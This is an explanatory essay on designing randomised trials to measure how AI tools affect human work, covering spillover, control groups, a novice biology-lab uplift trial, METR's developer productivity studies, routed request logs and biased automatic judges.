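If researchers randomise people, each participant works under one condition throughout, so nothing they learn from the AI system can help them on tasks they do without it. But differences in ability between participants add to the error of the estimate.

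If researchers assign tasks, each participant does some with AI and some without, and general ability cancels out. Suppose n people do m tasks each, half of the tasks in each condition. Let σ_b² be the variance between people and σ_w² the variance between one person's tasks. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the variance of the estimated effect is

assigning persons: 4(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n

assigning tasks: 4σ_w²/(nm)

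The variance of the estimate is 1 + mσ_b²/σ_w² times as large when we randomise people as when we randomise tasks within each person. If people differ from one another as much as one person's tasks do (σ_b² = σ_w²), and each person does ten tasks (m = 10), the ratio is 11. A trial that randomised people would then need 176 participants to be as precise as one that randomised tasks within each of 16 people. But people probably don't all benefit equally, and we would learn little about how other people would respond by giving the same 16 more tasks.

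Learning can bias the results of this design. Suppose an assistant saves a programmer 30 minutes on each task, and what she learns from it saves her 10 minutes on later tasks she does without it. On those later tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 20 minutes. The design is also unsuitable for studying complete beginners over a long period, because they gain experience during the trial.

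### Teams and sites

People also learn from each other. Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, where the effects of AI reach others through shared strategies or collaboration, from contamination, where people in the control group use the forbidden tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing a unit of randomisation that matches the way people influence one another. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

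Suppose a coding assistant raises its users' success rate by 20 points, and tips from those users raise the success rate of colleagues in the same office who don't have it by 10 points. If researchers give the assistant to a random half of each office, they will measure an effect of 10 points. If they randomise whole offices to have the assistant or not, they will measure the full 20 points.

However, people in the same office tend to have similar results, so each additional colleague provides less new information. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between offices. With m people in each office, assigning offices multiplies the variance of the estimate by

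1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six people per office and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 1.5, so 60 programmers provide as much information as 40 unrelated ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, including the 10-point bias from spillover, for success rates near 50%.

| What the researchers assign | 60 programmers in 10 offices | 600 programmers in 100 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Individual programmers | 16.3 | 10.8 |
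| Whole offices | 15.8 | 5.0 |

The two designs are about equally inaccurate in the small trial, but assigning offices is clearly better in the large one, because adding participants reduces random error but not bias. With only ten offices, matching them in pairs could also help.

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce new tools in stages anyway, and that researchers could use this to measure the tools' effects. If a company randomises the order in which its offices get a tool, researchers can compare offices that have it with offices still waiting in the same week. This is more reliable than comparing each office before and after it gets the tool, because the model or the workload may have changed in the meantime.

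### Controls and strata

The measured effect depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If people succeed 40% of the time with no help, 55% with a web search and 60% with a language model, the model's effect is 20 percentage points compared with no help and 5 compared with a search. The experts described controls ranging from basic internet search to human advisers. One pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to some earlier tool.

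*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to justify their choice of control, which may be no tool, another tool, standard practice or a placebo interface. A placebo interface has the same layout as the AI version but lacks the AI features, so that the effect of a better screen design isn't mistaken for a benefit of AI. For a decision about releasing a new model, the most useful comparison may be with the models already available.

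Keeping AI from a control group is harder than keeping an experimental drug from one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model that raises success by 20 points, the measured difference is 15 points. This is the intention-to-treat estimate, which compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, regardless of what people then did. The guidelines recommend it as the main result. As a second analysis, researchers can recover the 20 points by dividing 15 by 0.75, the difference between the groups in the share of people who used the model. This correction assumes that assignment affects results only through use of the model. Comparing users with non-users would undo the randomisation, because people choose whether to cheat.

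The experts suggested monitoring the control group, handing out restricted laptops and keeping the groups apart. Some also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit breaking the rules without losing pay or facing another penalty.

Prior experience with AI is an obvious covariate to balance. One expert expected complete novices to benefit little until they had learned to use the tool. The guidelines advise researchers to first measure participants' AI experience and knowledge of the subject, and then randomise within strata. For trials with fewer than 500 people, they recommend blocks, such as groups of four in which two people get the AI system. Testing whether AI helps experienced users more than others requires about four times as many participants as testing for an average effect.

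### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks, using harmless materials. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

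Participants chose a morning or an afternoon session, and an independent statistician then randomised them within each session with equal probability. Hong and colleagues stratified by session only to make sure there was enough laboratory space. The seed came from a public source of random numbers run by NIST, the American standards institute, at a time registered in advance, so outsiders can check the draw.

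The groups were similar on most characteristics, including prior experience in biology. But 12 of the 77 people with language models had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 of the 76 with internet only. About 3% of random assignments would produce a split at least this uneven, which is unremarkable when researchers record dozens of characteristics. Stratifying on education or rerandomising could have prevented the imbalance.

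The main outcome was completing the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with internet only (6.6%) completed it. In the table, a positive difference or a ratio above 1 favours language models.

| Outcome | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
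| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. The interval for the difference in core sequence completion excludes both gains. However, either gain would slightly more than double the success rate, and the interval for the ratio doesn't exclude that. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that these models enabled a large share of novices to finish the sequence, but they may still have doubled the small share who could, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people might attempt something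 dangerous.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The combined evidence suggests a modest benefit but does not establish it.

In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (one-sided p = 0.025). But this comparison selects people by their attendance after randomisation, and the models may have influenced who kept coming. Randomisation therefore protects it less well than the comparison of all 153 people.

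Contamination was probably minor. Only four people in the control group reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The groups also worked in separate spaces, which limited spillover, but any effect of the spaces themselves would look like an effect of AI.

Participants with language models gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison can stay fair if such a change reaches the whole treated group at once. The result then applies to several models over one summer rather than to any single one. If some participants had received the new models earlier than others, the treatment would have differed within the group.

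Results for computer-based work look different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered over 17% of biology tasks correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with internet only. Manual laboratory skills may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the studies also used different participants and measures. Neither result shows the effect of AI on biology in general, and the laboratory trial doesn't show what models released after the summer of 2025 can do.

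### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Experienced developers worked on real tasks from open-source software projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the study had sixteen developers, who worked on mature projects of their own.

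In August 2025 METR started a follow-up with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) gives the following estimates of how AI changed the time per task.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial is fairly strong evidence against an average speed-up on those tasks with the tools of early 2025. But its interval only just excludes zero, and corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI.

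*Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged in the follow-up, but in METR's figures it moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. The two intervals overlap slightly, but if the errors of the two estimates are independent, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. Part of the change may be due to which developers returned.

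METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data behind its new estimates an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity, because developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment selectively. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links this selection to work that developers expected AI to speed up. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says more bluntly that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it.

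An example with invented numbers shows how refusal distorts a trial. A developer has ten tasks. Four take three hours without AI and one hour with it, and the other six take two hours either way. The averages are the expected values over many random draws.

| What the developer does | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes all ten tasks as assigned | 2.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 33% |
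| Keeps the four tasks out of the trial | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 0% |
| Drops any of the four that she would have to do without AI | 2.0 hours | 1.6 hours | 20% |

She can keep tasks out before the draw and still have a fair comparison, but it will cover only the tasks on which AI doesn't help. If she drops tasks after learning their assignment, the comparison is biased, and the bias can go in either direction. Suppose the four tasks were short ones that took an hour without AI and half an hour with it. The true saving over all ten would be 12.5%, but the trial would measure 30%, because only long tasks would remain in the condition without AI.

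METR thinks that AI probably did speed up developers in late 2025, and that the speed-up could be much larger among the missing developers and tasks. The reanalysis of the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) is consistent with this. It found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before the draw, so the assignment could not influence them. But the reanalysis covers only work that stayed in the experiment, so it can't measure the effect on the missing work. Developers' own reports can't reliably supply that estimate either, since METR found in the first trial that they can be quite unreliable.

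Task times have also become harder to interpret, because many developers now run several AI agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks that would each take her 40 minutes by hand, and all three finish after an hour. Each task has taken 50% longer than by hand, but her output has doubled, from one task every 40 minutes to an average of one every 20. For such work, a trial could randomise whole days instead of single tasks and measure how much a developer completes in each day.

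To limit selective refusal, researchers can have participants list all their upcoming tasks and predict the benefit of AI for each one before randomisation. They should then keep every listed task in the analysis, or at least report which ones are missing. Researchers can also give the control group an older AI tool. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept last year's version, but the trial would then measure the benefit of upgrading, not of AI as a whole. METR is considering methods that don't need such a control group, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

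### Why routed logs mislead

A company could send each incoming live request to one of two models at random. This avoids the problem of trial participants refusing their assignment, and there are far more requests than a trial has participants. Most companies already log requests and results, but a user or an automatic router usually chose the model for each logged request.

Suppose a router sends most routine requests to a cheap model and most sensitive ones to a strong model, and that the strong model fails half as often as the cheap one on both kinds of request.

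| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests received | 7,200 | 800 |
| Sensitive requests received | 200 | 1,800 |
| Failure rate, routine | 2% | 1% |
| Failure rate, sensitive | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Failure rate with random assignment | 5.6% | 2.8% |

In the log, the better model appears to fail almost three times as often because it received nearly all the difficult requests. The evaluator could correct this comparison by reweighting the two strata. She could not if users had sent the better model the sensitive questions they found hardest, because nobody records how hard a user finds a question.

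A router that chooses models partly at random solves this problem if it records the probability of each choice. The evaluator can then use the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, if both models had some chance of receiving every request. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied six datasets on model choice, none of which recorded these probabilities.

A company without these records can set aside a small share of its traffic for random assignment. With a million requests a month and a 2% share, each model would receive about 10,000. The 2.8-point difference in the example would then have a standard error of about 0.3 points. To avoid giving users worse answers to sensitive questions, the company could instead copy a random sample of requests and run both models on them privately. This works if experts can grade the answers, but it can't measure outcomes that depend on the user,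 such as whether a customer's problem was solved.

The company also has to decide whether to assign single requests or whole conversations. In a conversation, one model's answer influences what the user asks next, so switching models halfway mixes their effects. Assigning whole conversations avoids this, but requests from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 requests in each conversation and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the variance nearly doubles. A company with heavy traffic can easily collect enough conversations to make up for this. It should also run both models during the same period, because comparing this week's new model with last week's old one would mix the change of model with any change in the requests.

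### The evaluator's own error

Grading 20,000 answers a month by hand is impractical, so a company will probably use an automatic judge, often another language model. Random assignment doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose model A gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and model B 87% of the time, but the judge passes 92% of B's answers because they are longer. If it grades A's answers correctly, B will seem better however many randomly assigned requests the company evaluates.

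Khosravi and Huo analyse this problem for a company that must choose a model for each kind of work within a fixed budget. They start with a table of average scores from the log. For each model, they re-evaluate random samples from some kinds of work and calculate

correction = average of (score in the log − score in the random sample)

They subtract this correction from the model's other scores in the log. Doing so removes the selection bias to the extent that the bias is similar across kinds of work, and it assumes the judge's average error is the same in the log as in the random samples.

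An error by the judge doesn't always change the decision. If the judge adds 5 points to every model's score on customer letters, the models' ranking on that task stays the same. If it adds 5 points to only one model's scores, the company may choose the wrong model.

To find out whether such errors could matter, Khosravi and Huo assume a limit on how far scores may overstate true quality. Suppose model A scores 90 and model B scores 88 on some kind of work, and either score may be up to 5 points too high. A's true quality could be as low as 85 while B's is 88, so the scores don't settle which model is better. If B had scored 84, A would be at least as good as B in every case the limit allows, and the company could stop testing.

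When one budget covers many kinds of work, the choices depend on each other, but one extra calculation is enough to check whether errors in the scores could change the best plan. The computer finds the best affordable plan, then lowers the score of every model in that plan to the bottom of its range, raises all other scores to the top of theirs, and searches again. If the original plan is still the best, no error within these ranges can make another affordable plan better. Otherwise, the company should look for further evidence where the two plans differ.

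On real data, with the range of judge errors that Khosravi and Huo measured, this test settled the choice in only 1 of 210 cases. They also had one company log that contained both the automatic score and the outcome that mattered. Trusting that log gave quality 0.00176 units below that of the best plan, and their method reduced this loss by only 11%, to 0.00157. On LLMRouterBench, a collection whose scores they treated as accurate, the method removed 32% of the loss.

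When the judge may favour one model, the company should pay experts to grade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Sending more random traffic to the same judge would make the estimate more precise but would not remove any bias in the judge's grades.
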